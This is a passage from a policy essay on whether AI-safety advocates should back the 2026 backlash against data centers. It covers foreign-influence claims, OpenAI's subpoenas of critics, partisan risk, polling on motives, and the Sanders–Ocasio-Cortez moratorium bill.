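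NPR reporters checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found that its 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. A 2024 filing can't rule out a payment in 2026. NPR asked O'Leary about his claims several times, but he did not respond. He had an obvious interest in the outcome. The nonprofit had filed a lawsuit on behalf of five residents near the site, and public opposition eventually led him to agree to cut the project to a quarter of its original size.

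Industry groups made a broader claim, that China and its proxies were spreading hostile posts on social media. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* lists among their examples a Facebook page called "Indiana Life" run from Bangladesh. A foreign address doesn't show that a government is involved. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a social media analysis company, found several such pages and thought they might exist only to earn money. The industry groups admitted to Axios that they couldn't say exactly how many posts came from China or its proxies.

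OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes one actual Chinese operation, a group of accounts that probably belonged to a private company working for provincial governments in China. Its staff posed as Americans, used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comics about data centers and electricity bills, and posted them on X beside links to real news stories about power auctions like PJM's. OpenAI banned the accounts but found no sign that the posts had reached many people. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at the company, told reporters that "the debate existed already."

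OpenAI needs data centers and would have gained from finding that China was behind the opposition to them, so its conclusion that the campaign had little effect is more believable. Independent researchers agree. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much", though he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers. WIRED quotes Graphika's view that Americans are leading the online discussion. The Ford School's *Green* reports that the University of Michigan's Ben Green also doubted that China was behind the opposition, because a campaign on that scale would take immense resources that China could better use elsewhere.

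The episode also shows how exposing a hidden speaker differs from exposing a false claim. The accounts posing as Americans complained about a problem much like the one households in PJM face. Unmasking them neither solved that problem nor weakened the case for redress. If the accounts had invented the price increase and residents had repeated it, the residents would have lost credibility too.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, made the most detailed case about who funds opposition to data centers. It includes the funding of CodePink, an anti-war group that opposes Meta's data centers. About a quarter of CodePink's budget has come from the network of Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits and has reported ties to the Chinese Communist Party. This doesn't show that China directs CodePink or that CodePink started the opposition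 to data centers. The institute acknowledged that prosecutors had not charged any organization in the network with acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

The institute's case against foreign billionaires is weaker. The institute estimates that charities with foreign ties have given American advocacy groups over $2 billion, but the only total it offers for groups opposing data centers is $39 million, about 2 percent as much. It does not show that donors gave the $39 million to oppose data centers. Of the more than 230 groups that signed Food & Water Watch's December letter, it names six that received money from the British-founded Oak Foundation or from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss.

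The institute also finds it suspicious that Sanders introduced his moratorium bill 107 days after the letter. But the letter publicly asked Congress to act, and Sanders had endorsed a national moratorium within weeks of it. The institute leaves open whether the foreign sources coordinate with one another. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, previously worked for Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company, so he too comes from an industry with a stake in the fight. WSAU reports that the institute later claimed a small socialist party had delayed, blocked or reduced $23.6 billion of data center investment, but the party may have changed very little if it joined fights that many residents had already started.

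### OpenAI's subpoenas

During its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and it suggested that they were somehow connected to him, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

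OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, an AI safety nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53, a Californian bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes two subpoenas in August, one to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin recalled that a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15* (thezvi) reproduces an account in which he also said that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill.

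Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this routine fact-finding and said using a sheriff was standard procedure. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's effort to stop the restructuring. But it could have asked who paid for the brief without demanding messages about a state bill. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said he would gladly have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded his group.

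OpenAI had a financial interest in the restructuring that some of these groups opposed, and Musk owns a competitor. OpenAI could therefore benefit from discovering that he had funded its critics, or just from making people suspect it. Suspicion alone harmed The Midas Project. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena.

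### Whether restraint buys anything

A cynic could conclude from these cases that safety advocates gain nothing by being careful. O'Leary accused Alliance for a Better Utah of taking Chinese money, even though it had no known Chinese funding. If opponents will allege hidden motives whatever advocates do, the cynic would argue, advocates may as well hide their motives and get the benefit.

The usual view is that people can rebut only false accusations. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a residents' campaign has a secret sponsor. Opponents accuse every campaign of having one, so the accusation alone should not change his estimate. Then a reporter investigates. If there is a secret sponsor, she has a 30 percent chance of finding a document that proves it. If there isn't, she has a 1 percent chance of finding something that wrongly looks like proof.

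If she finds such a document, the legislator should think it 88 percent likely that the campaign has a secret sponsor. If she finds nothing, he should lower his estimate to 15 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how restraint can help. It makes convincing evidence for the accusation 30 times less likely to turn up, though it doesn't prevent the accusation itself.

Real audiences are less careful than this legislator and may believe a false accusation. Psychologists found in 2015 that people who had seen a conspiracy theory about global warming were less willing to sign a petition for measures to reduce warming or to give money to charity. The Midas Project had trouble with insurers because of an unproven accusation. Even an honest group should therefore expect some damage, as well as the cost of answering subpoenas.

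A true finding can make much larger accusations more believable. The Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned had reached almost nobody, but on the day it announced the ban, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion about data centers. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to encourage further claims of foreign meddling. If reporters proved that a safety group had secretly run even one residents' campaign, opponents would have a far better example than those accounts, and they could use it against groups that had done nothing of the kind.

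A speaker can recover more easily from an honest factual error than from a deliberate one. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* recounts a thousandfold error in a water figure in *Empire of AI* before turning to the alleged foreign campaign. It also reports that Karen Hao, the book's author, acknowledged and corrected the error. A correction would not have protected a campaigner who had known the figure was wrong.

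Restraint won't stop the accusations, but it does make a difference. It matters most to groups that expect to be asking for laws on frontier AI for years, because each new investigation gives their opponents another chance to find a hidden motive or a false claim.

### The Climate Emergency Fund

The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive but non-violent climate protest, has said publicly what it funds and why, leaving investigators little to expose. It announced in an article for Common Dreams that more than a third of its grant support so far in 2026 had gone to groups planning campaigns around data centers and AI. Its stated reasons were electricity bills, secret deals between developers and local governments, and the gas and coal that data centers will burn. It also urged other donors to pay for the movement's salaries, lawyers and trainers.

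The fund even volunteered facts that an opponent could use. It gives money to new groups quickly, "sometimes before they have a name", and then stays closely involved with them. If a reporter had uncovered this, it would have looked like proof that outsiders had manufactured the movement. It also fits poorly with the fund's description of the movement as organic. A critic might fairly ask how much of a group's direction comes from a donor that arrived before it had a name, but can't claim to have exposed the donor, because the fund disclosed its role itself.

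Openness does give accusers material. The Bitcoin Policy Institute used the Wyss Foundation's own published list for one of its examples, a $1,255,000 grant to an affiliate of a group that signed the December letter. The charge was weak because the grant was already public and the institute could not show that the foundation had hidden anything about it.

People at a county hearing won't learn from an article on a national website who pays the organiser sitting next to them, so the groups that receive the fund's money would have to tell them. Disclosure would also be easier for the fund than for a safety group, because the fund's concern about pollution is close to what many residents already say, and it presents their electricity bills as part of the same fight. A funder that feared extinction would have to tell a farmer that it was paying for his lawyer because AI might kill everyone, and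 some farmers would turn the money down.

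## Partisanship, misplaced credit and lost allies inside AI companies

An advocate who uses environmental, copyright or liability fights to slow AI can make limits on frontier AI harder to win, even if she is open about her reasons. Republicans may come to see AI safety as a left-wing environmental cause. Politicians may take credit for blocking data centers without limiting the models. Researchers at AI companies who share her fears may come to see her as an enemy.

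### The fear of a left-wing label

When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were about to propose a national data center moratorium in March 2026, a LessWrong post warned that it could hurt AI safety. Its author shared Sanders's fear that people might lose control of a superintelligent AI, and credited him for saying so. But much of the opposition to data centers comes from complaints about water and energy, which the author found unconvincing. The post predicted that the public would hear the bill as another such complaint, whatever Sanders intended. Opponents of regulation in the technology industry could then present AI safety as "left-wing populist environmentalism", and every later proposal to regulate computing power would have to overcome that association.

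The author hoped the bill would fail after making it respectable to discuss a pause, but also conceded in the post that a six-to-twelve-month moratorium might turn out well by delaying the biggest decisions until a better president took office after the 2028 election.

People who follow the subject closely disagree about what Sanders is emphasising. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls him one of the few politicians to ground a moratorium in AI safety. On the magazine's Substack, a reader pointed out that the bill opens with quotations about lost jobs and extinction, and the writer replied that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity, the environment and jobs. If a senator who talks openly about extinction can still come across as mainly worried about electricity, an advocate who talks only about wells is unlikely to control how people classify her.

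Some conservative writers have made the connection the post warned about. The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* compares the moratorium movement to the Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against a nuclear plant in New Hampshire in the 1970s. The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* calls the moratorium a plan for censorship and describes Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, as a "scorched earth leftist". But it also complains that Tegmark's ideas have gained influence in Florida, which has a Republican governor.

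Staying out of data center fights might not prevent such attacks. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht considers why David Sacks kept denouncing safety advocates when they were perhaps the "least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp" among his side's critics. If that description is right, their distance from the left gave them little protection from Sacks, though it may still have mattered to undecided Republicans.

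Many Republicans distrust the AI industry for reasons of their own. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how they helped defeat a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Senator Josh Hawley and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon fought the ban, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, objected that it would undo a law protecting children. Others had religious objections to building something greater than the human mind. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. But this happened months before the campaign for a national data center moratorium began, so it doesn't show whether these Republicans would keep supporting the cause if it came to look left-wing.

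Polls taken after Sanders announced his bill are more informative. Heatmap found in late May that 66 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans supported a national moratorium. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area, a gap of 15 points. In the same survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans agreed that the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points.

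The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, because a survey of 1,320 people includes only a few hundred from each party. Still, the survey provides no evidence that data centers divide the parties more than AI regulation does. An advocate who switched from AI regulation to data centers would not obviously be moving from a neutral issue to a partisan one.

### Fracking and the Green New Deal

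Issues that start out bipartisan can become partisan. In Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch recalls the campaign against fracking, which extracts natural gas by forcing water into rock. At first, many Republicans in New York were angry about fracking. After the state banned it in 2014, he expected other states to follow, but the industry and Republican officials portrayed the campaign as an environmentalist plot against energy and workers. Only five states ban fracking today.

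The Green New Deal became partisan much faster. Ocasio-Cortez and other progressive Democrats promoted it as a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions and create jobs. In *The Development of Partisan Polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) found that 64 percent of Republican voters supported the plan in December 2018 when the researchers described it to them. By April 2019, support had fallen to 44 percent. Republicans who had heard more about the plan liked it less, and regular Fox News viewers had heard more.

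This is a weaker warning than it looks for a moratorium that also carries Ocasio-Cortez's name, because early support for the Green New Deal was unusually soft. About four-fifths of voters had heard nothing about it in December, and the survey gave Republicans an appealing description that did not mention Democrats' backing. By contrast, Republicans have learned about data centers from electricity bills, county hearings and years of news coverage, and a majority supported a national moratorium two months after the two politicians announced theirs. Two months is too short to rule out a slower decline like the one Beauchamp described.

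There are some signs that opposition to data centers is becoming partisan. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed to a local data center, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Support for data centers then fell most among Democrats between January and July, according to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026). Democrats have also begun to win elections on the issue. Caltech describes how they won seats on Georgia's utility commission in campaigns that brought up data centers' demand for electricity. Republicans who lose such races might adopt the issue, as some already have, or start defending data centers because Democrats attack them.

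The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* warns about the same label for a different reason. It supports a moratorium but argues that the bill's talk of redistribution and climate justice could make the moratorium feel like "someone else's cause" to rural conservatives. According to the article, they come to hearings because they believe that people who live with the consequences should decide. A safety advocate would need to worry about this too, because a campaign without rural Republicans would lack support in many of the places where companies want to build.

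### Voters who think politicians have dealt with AI

Masley also worries that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to prevent a catastrophe. Once a politician had passed a moratorium, or merely called for one, the public might feel that somebody had done something about AI. Anyone who then proposed to regulate frontier models would be asking for a second AI bill. Masley says he doesn't know whether this will happen, and that voters might get both the moratorium and the regulation.

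The credit could also be undeserved, because a politician might be applauded for stopping a data center that would never have been built. According to Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), local campaigns seem to do best against speculative proposals that developers were unlikely to build anyway. Well-funded projects are harder to stop. Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 residents, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them go ahead.

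Masley's fear will come true only if voters treat a ban on data centers as a policy on AI, which depends partly on why they dislike data centers.

### What the polls say about motives

Several pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether they would oppose a data center near their home or in their area, and the results varied widely.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | US adults | 71% |
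| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May | 6,872 registered voters | 34% |
| Heatmap | 15–28 May | 4,118 registered voters | 71% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Heatmap | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | about 75% |

The August figure comes from NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), and the Milltown figure from Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Gallup asked specifically about data centers for AI. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter chose that answer.

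Milltown's result is hard to reconcile with Heatmap's from the same month. In Milltown's poll, 38 percent would support a data center near home and 28 percent took neither side. Even if all of that 28 percent had opposed one, total opposition would have been only 62 percent. Milltown recruited people from online panels and deliberately included more voters from five states with data center projects, while Heatmap's pollster contacted voters by text message. Either method could have skewed the answers. Milltown also advises AI companies, but it reported a result unfavorable to them, with 49 percent of voters supporting a moratorium and only 16 percent opposing one.

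Milltown's most quoted finding is that only 8 percent of opponents know of a data center near their home. In Bove's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026), Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch says of such distant opponents, "What they oppose is AI." But Bove also reports that only 8 percent of all Americans are sure that they live near one. Opponents are therefore about as likely as anyone else to have a data center nearby, and their motives can't be inferred from the figure. Someone who lives far from a data center can still fear that the next one will raise her electricity bill.

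The reasons people give pollsters depend on how the question is asked. In the Milltown survey, 67 percent of voters pointed to rising energy bills and 59 percent to the prospect that companies would keep the gains from AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* gave people five factors, one of them AI development, and close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said they considered all five. But when the researchers asked opponents to explain their position in their own words, the most common were "water", "resources" and "environment".

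In a separate web survey in April, Gallup also let opponents answer in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, about a fifth mentioned the effect on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Masley calculates that between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI. He can't narrow the range because Gallup didn't report how many people it counted under both general and specific concerns about the technology.

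However, a reason that many people give may explain little of the difference between supporters and opponents of data centers. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 people in which about two-thirds expected a data center to raise local electricity prices. Worries about the community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining whether people supported one.

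Polling favors Masley's view that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between Annenberg's February–March survey and its summer survey, while expectations about AI's effect on the country barely moved. Frequent AI users were much less gloomy about AI than non-users, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent versus 64 percent). The share of Americans who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28 percent in August 2025 to 53 percent in May 2026, according to *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer 2026).

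That evidence doesn't show that AI is irrelevant. A woman who has disliked AI for years may have learned only this spring that she could object to it at a zoning meeting. Her opinion of AI would not have changed, but it would still be the reason she went.

Masley's two arguments are in tension. If people oppose data centers because of water and bills, a moratorium should leave their demand for AI regulation as strong as before. It would satisfy that demand only if they saw it as a way to control AI. Both arguments can be right if politicians and journalists present the moratorium as a tough stance on AI and voters accept that description, even though they supported it because of water. The danger then comes more from how leaders describe the moratorium than from the residents who asked for it.

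So far, demand for regulation has held up. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring, even as local moratoriums spread. This is a weak test of how pauses affect that demand, because New York announced the first statewide pause only five days before the survey ended. A better test would compare voters' views in New York or Texas a year after their pauses with views in similar states that had none.

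### Whether one danger distracts from another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best-known experiments on whether worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about another. Critics of AI safety had long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi showed different headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

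Safety advocates sometimes cite this as evidence that the two concerns can coexist. But Masley fears the reverse, that attention to a present harm will crowd out action on catastrophe. People who already worry a lot about jobs and privacy may keep those worries after reading about extinction, but that doesn't show that people with only a faint worry about extinction would keep it through a year of news about AI's water use.

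The experiments also measured concern, while Masley's argument is about credit. A voter could remain just as worried about frontier AI and still believe her governor had dealt with it. To test this, researchers could tell some participants their state had banned data centers, tell others nothing, and ask both groups whether the state still needed a law on testing frontier models.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the experiments to defend talking about present harms first. Its author accepts that the danger of extinction is real, and notes that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures. But the author thinks extinction is the wrong opening for a mass audience. An advocate following this advice could begin with water, as long as she eventually gets to extinction. If she never does,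 her listeners have no reason to connect the moratorium with frontier models, and they may well consider the matter settled once the county stops building.

### Sympathetic people inside the companies

One reader of Remmelt Ellen's plan for lawsuits thought that "nuisance lawsuits" would turn sympathetic people inside AI companies against safety advocates and convince them that the advocates were not acting in good faith. The reader had no objection to protests or to lobbying for a moratorium. The reader might also have accepted losing these allies if the suits could prevent a catastrophe, but expected them to be only a minor irritation to the companies.

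Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had helped the companies train and sell larger models. He pointed to animal welfare groups, which publicise a company's failings, draft binding commitments for it to sign and keep raising the pressure. He thought that advocates who rejected every forceful campaign because executives might stop talking to them were conceding that the executives held all the power. The reader then agreed that the old approach had relied too heavily on persuasion from inside, and that advocates needed to add outside pressure. The reader later added that the old approach had made more sense when the movement was small and the public seemed out of reach.

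They ended up closer than they began, but Ellen had mostly answered a worry about company leaders, while the reader had mentioned sympathetic insiders, who include ordinary researchers. An executive can stay on good terms with advocates for years without giving them anything, whereas a researcher can refuse to work on a project or warn the public about it. Ellen valued such researchers. He guessed that at least half of OpenAI's researchers worried about extinction, and wondered how much might change if one of them released internal documents.

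A lawsuit may require those researchers to hand over messages and sit through depositions, and the company's lawyers will probably tell them to stop talking to outsiders. But it may also bring out documents that a worried employee could not lawfully publish. Whether researchers resent the suit depends largely on whether it is a nuisance. An engineer who thinks her company should not have downloaded pirated books has little reason to resent authors who sue over it, even if a safety group openly helps them. She has more reason to resent a weak case filed only to waste her time.

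A safety group's involvement in litigation against OpenAI did not stop at least one senior insider from taking its side. After OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had backed Elon Musk in court, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. This is a small piece of evidence, since he is one person and was criticising his employer's response rather than praising the original suit.

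Insiders also matter more now than when Ellen wrote, and safety advocates have more support among them to lose. Both companies and their staff supported the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, while technology companies were fighting dozens of copyright suits, so lawsuits in general do not seem to turn insiders against slowing down. But authors and publishers brought those suits for their own reasons. The reader feared suits that safety advocates arrange to cause delay, and there are hardly any of those to learn from.

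### "Plan B is Bernie"

The opposite prediction is that a harsh proposal helps moderate ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. In March 2026 the White House was proposing limited federal rules and a ban on states making their own. Carson thought the plan's supporters were taking a risk by betting so heavily on it. If they failed, he said, "plan B is Bernie at the moment", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*.

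His remark suggests a bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects a law on testing frontier models to cost it $1 billion and a national moratorium to cost it $20 billion. If the moratorium has a 2 percent chance of passing, its expected cost is $400 million, less than the cost of the testing law, so the company will fight the testing law. If the chance rises to 10 percent, the expected cost is $2 billion, and the company should accept the testing law if doing so ends the threat of a moratorium.

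That last condition is a problem for indirect slowing. A farmer in Newton County who fears for his well will keep objecting even if Congress passes a law on model testing. Safety advocates can't make him stop, so they have little to offer companies in return for accepting their rules. The federal bill, by contrast, ties the end of its moratorium to new rules for AI. This gives a company that wants to build again a reason to help write those rules, although it may try to make them weak.

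Social scientists describe another way extremists can help moderates, called a *radical flank effect*. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it with two online experiments on 2,772 people in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and about a second group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical. The moderate group gained support when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants thought the moderate group was less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

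The effect came from radical tactics, however, not radical demands. Sen. Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill, which is a conventional tactic. His demand is no longer an outlier either. In February, after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium, Sanders said that people had first considered the idea "radical, fringe and Luddite" but no longer did. If most voters now support a moratorium, demanding one won't make a law on frontier models look mild, and may make it look timid, as Masley fears.

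The experiments therefore offer Carson little support, but they don't refute him, because he was describing the choices politicians and companies face. Those choices depend on whether a moratorium might really pass. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the bill "all but certain to fail" in March, and a company that believed this had no reason to bargain. The threat has probably become more believable at the state level since then, because New York and Texas have paused permits.

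### Laws and elections during the backlash

As the campaign against data centers grew, moderate rules on AI should have become easier to pass if Carson is right, and harder if Masley and the March post are right. The record so far doesn't settle the matter.

The two best-known state laws on catastrophic risk from AI came too early to test Masley's worry, which is about states that start with data centers. California's governor signed the transparency bill SB 53 in September 2025, a month before Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium. New York's legislature passed its law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The national campaign therefore can't explain why legislators voted for either law. New York shows that a state can have both a law on frontier models and a pause on data centers,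 but it passed the law on models first.

Most of the data center bills that made progress in early 2026 were modest. Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the bills generally helped states gather information about the industry. She also saw "no clear partisan divide". Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by December.

In early June, just after polls showed a majority for a national moratorium, Heatmap reported that the White House had abruptly abandoned its hands-off approach and was seeking early access to new models. Officials had a motive other than public opposition, so the change doesn't necessarily bear out Carson's prediction. Masley mentions that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. A government frightened by hacking would want to see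 new models early even if nobody had protested against data centers.

The November elections are just as hard to interpret. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor, 12 (35 percent) had backed bans or moratoriums, but that suggests the position helped them only if a smaller share of the losing candidates had backed them too. In Texas, the Republican governor paused permits, but voters still elected a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, to succeed him. Neither party was solely identified with the issue there. The count of governors also doesn't cover the winners' views on frontier AI.

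Stronger evidence would come from legislators or lobbyists who explained their choices. If a company's lobbyist wrote that it had accepted a testing law to avoid a moratorium, that would support Carson. If a committee chair dropped a testing bill because he or she thought the state had already dealt with AI by pausing data centers, that would support Masley. If a Republican dropped a testing bill because it sounded like something from Sanders, that would support the March post.

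## Coalitions that state all their reasons

Whatever its effect on the politics of AI, Sanders's bill is open about why people might support it. Its text sets out the fears of people worried about their electricity bills, their jobs or their lives. Safety advocates could be equally open at a county hearing or in a lawsuit, but they would lose any advantage from hiding their motives, and they would need allies willing to work with them even if those allies found their reasons absurd.

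### Agreeing on an act without agreeing why

In an *incompletely theorized agreement*, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) used the idea to explain how judges who disagree about the nature of justice still decide cases together. They agree on who wins and on a modest reason for the result, without settling their larger theories. Voters can also support the same law for different reasons. One may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because an ecosystem depends on it, and a third because it might yield a medicine.

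People can also agree on a principle but disagree about cases. Almost everyone condemns murder, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators use this when they tell an agency to make "reasonable" rules and leave others to argue over what that means. Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular questions could unite around abstract principles, while Sunstein was more interested in people who can't agree on principles but can agree on a case.

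In Sunstein's account, judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons may keep their theories to themselves. He considers this a form of respect, because nobody has to attack anyone else's deepest beliefs. His argument doesn't excuse Clara, who hid her fear of AI from her neighbors. The judges have finished once they sign the verdict, but allies in a campaign still have many decisions to make, and their reasons affect what they will decide. Clara can keep her moral philosophy private, but her neighbors need to know that she would keep fighting after their wells were safe.

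Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They saw a divide between scholars worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and scholars worried about more powerful future systems. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies while still disagreeing. They argued that this makes sense when the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse, which a scholar worried about criminals and one worried about catastrophe can both want.

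They supported the proposal with three episodes from history. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s also kept to a few concrete goals, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those defenses. Three hand-picked cases can't show that unity caused the successes. The cases also involved experts, who may find it easier to cooperate than a church group and a club of programmers.

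Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements are stopgaps with weaknesses. They can be brittle, because the partners may not know which future question will split them. A hasty agreement might cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. An agreement can also be too vague. If the partners agree only that developers should be "responsible", they have stopped arguing about their principles without gaining a policy.

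### What the moratorium bill would do

The draft of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begins with two lists of findings. The first has ten items, most of them warnings from technology executives. Six mention jobs that AI or robots might replace. One cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Only one concerns resource use, citing a Louisiana data center that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The second list collects calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Neither list mentions water, the most common complaint in Howell Township.

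The ban would cover any site where companies develop or run AI models "at scale", which the draft does not define. It would also cover any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware directly with liquid. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects in Asterisk that ordinary cloud computing centers can have these features too. The ban could therefore cover a building that mostly streams films. Purser puts AI at about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

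The bill is much stricter than most local moratoriums, which leave existing projects alone. Under the draft, construction and upgrades may not "commence or proceed". Read literally, this would stop work on half-finished buildings. It might also stop companies from putting new chips into existing data centers, since the definition of a data center includes its equipment. The delay could then begin immediately instead of in 2028.

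Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure eight things.

| Subject | Conditions for ending the ban |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release, so that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
| Jobs and wealth | Policies prevent job losses from AI; the public shares the wealth that AI companies generate |
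| Effects on communities | New data centers do not raise utility bills; they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment; affected communities can refuse them |
| Subsidies and labor | New data centers get no government subsidies; they create union jobs |

Congress would have to meet all eight conditions and expressly end the moratorium, although it could always repeal the ban without meeting any of them. Only the first condition deals with dangerous AI, and it applies to products before release, so it would not cover a model that a company used only internally.

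In Sunstein's terms, the ban is an agreement on a particular act, but several of the conditions are agreements on a principle. A union organiser, a farmer and a safety advocate could all support AI that is "safe and effective" without finding out what the others meant by it until Congress had to write the test.

The last part of the bill would forbid American companies to send chips and other computing hardware abroad for use in AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, unless the receiving country had laws comparable to the ones on this list. The United States doesn't have those laws, and probably no other country has all of them, so the ban would be close to total on its first day. It would apply to friendly countries as well as China, which would make it much harder for American companies to move blocked projects to the Gulf. Read strictly, the ban would also deny chips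 to a country that tested AI models carefully but had weak rules on union labor.

### Changing the order for different audiences

In February, Bernie Sanders's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* began with land, water and the cost of electricity. It said these were not the only reasons, then turned to the loss of tens of millions of jobs and finally to the fear that AI could escape human control. A month later, his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reversed this order. It opened with a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" and put electricity prices and the environment last among the safeguards. In the same announcement, Ocasio-Cortez gave different reasons, including government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills.

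Purser thinks the order in which Sanders gave his reasons in February shows that the campaign is really about opposing local construction. But Sanders was responding to a city that had just paused construction for local reasons, so it was natural to start with those. Purser herself doesn't think Sanders's fear of AI is a pretext. She cites his conversations with Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a letter he wrote to President Reagan in 1982, as mayor of Burlington, warning that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet. Sanders has worried about human extinction for more than forty years, so he probably didn't take up the concern to block construction.

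People normally begin with the reason their listeners care about most, which isn't concealment in itself. It becomes concealment if they leave out a reason that would have changed their listeners' decision. Anyone who read the February statement to the end learned that Sanders also feared losing control of AI. He would have been less honest if he had counted on nobody reading that far, like the campaigner who was content for voters to overlook a ballot measure's clause about untested models.

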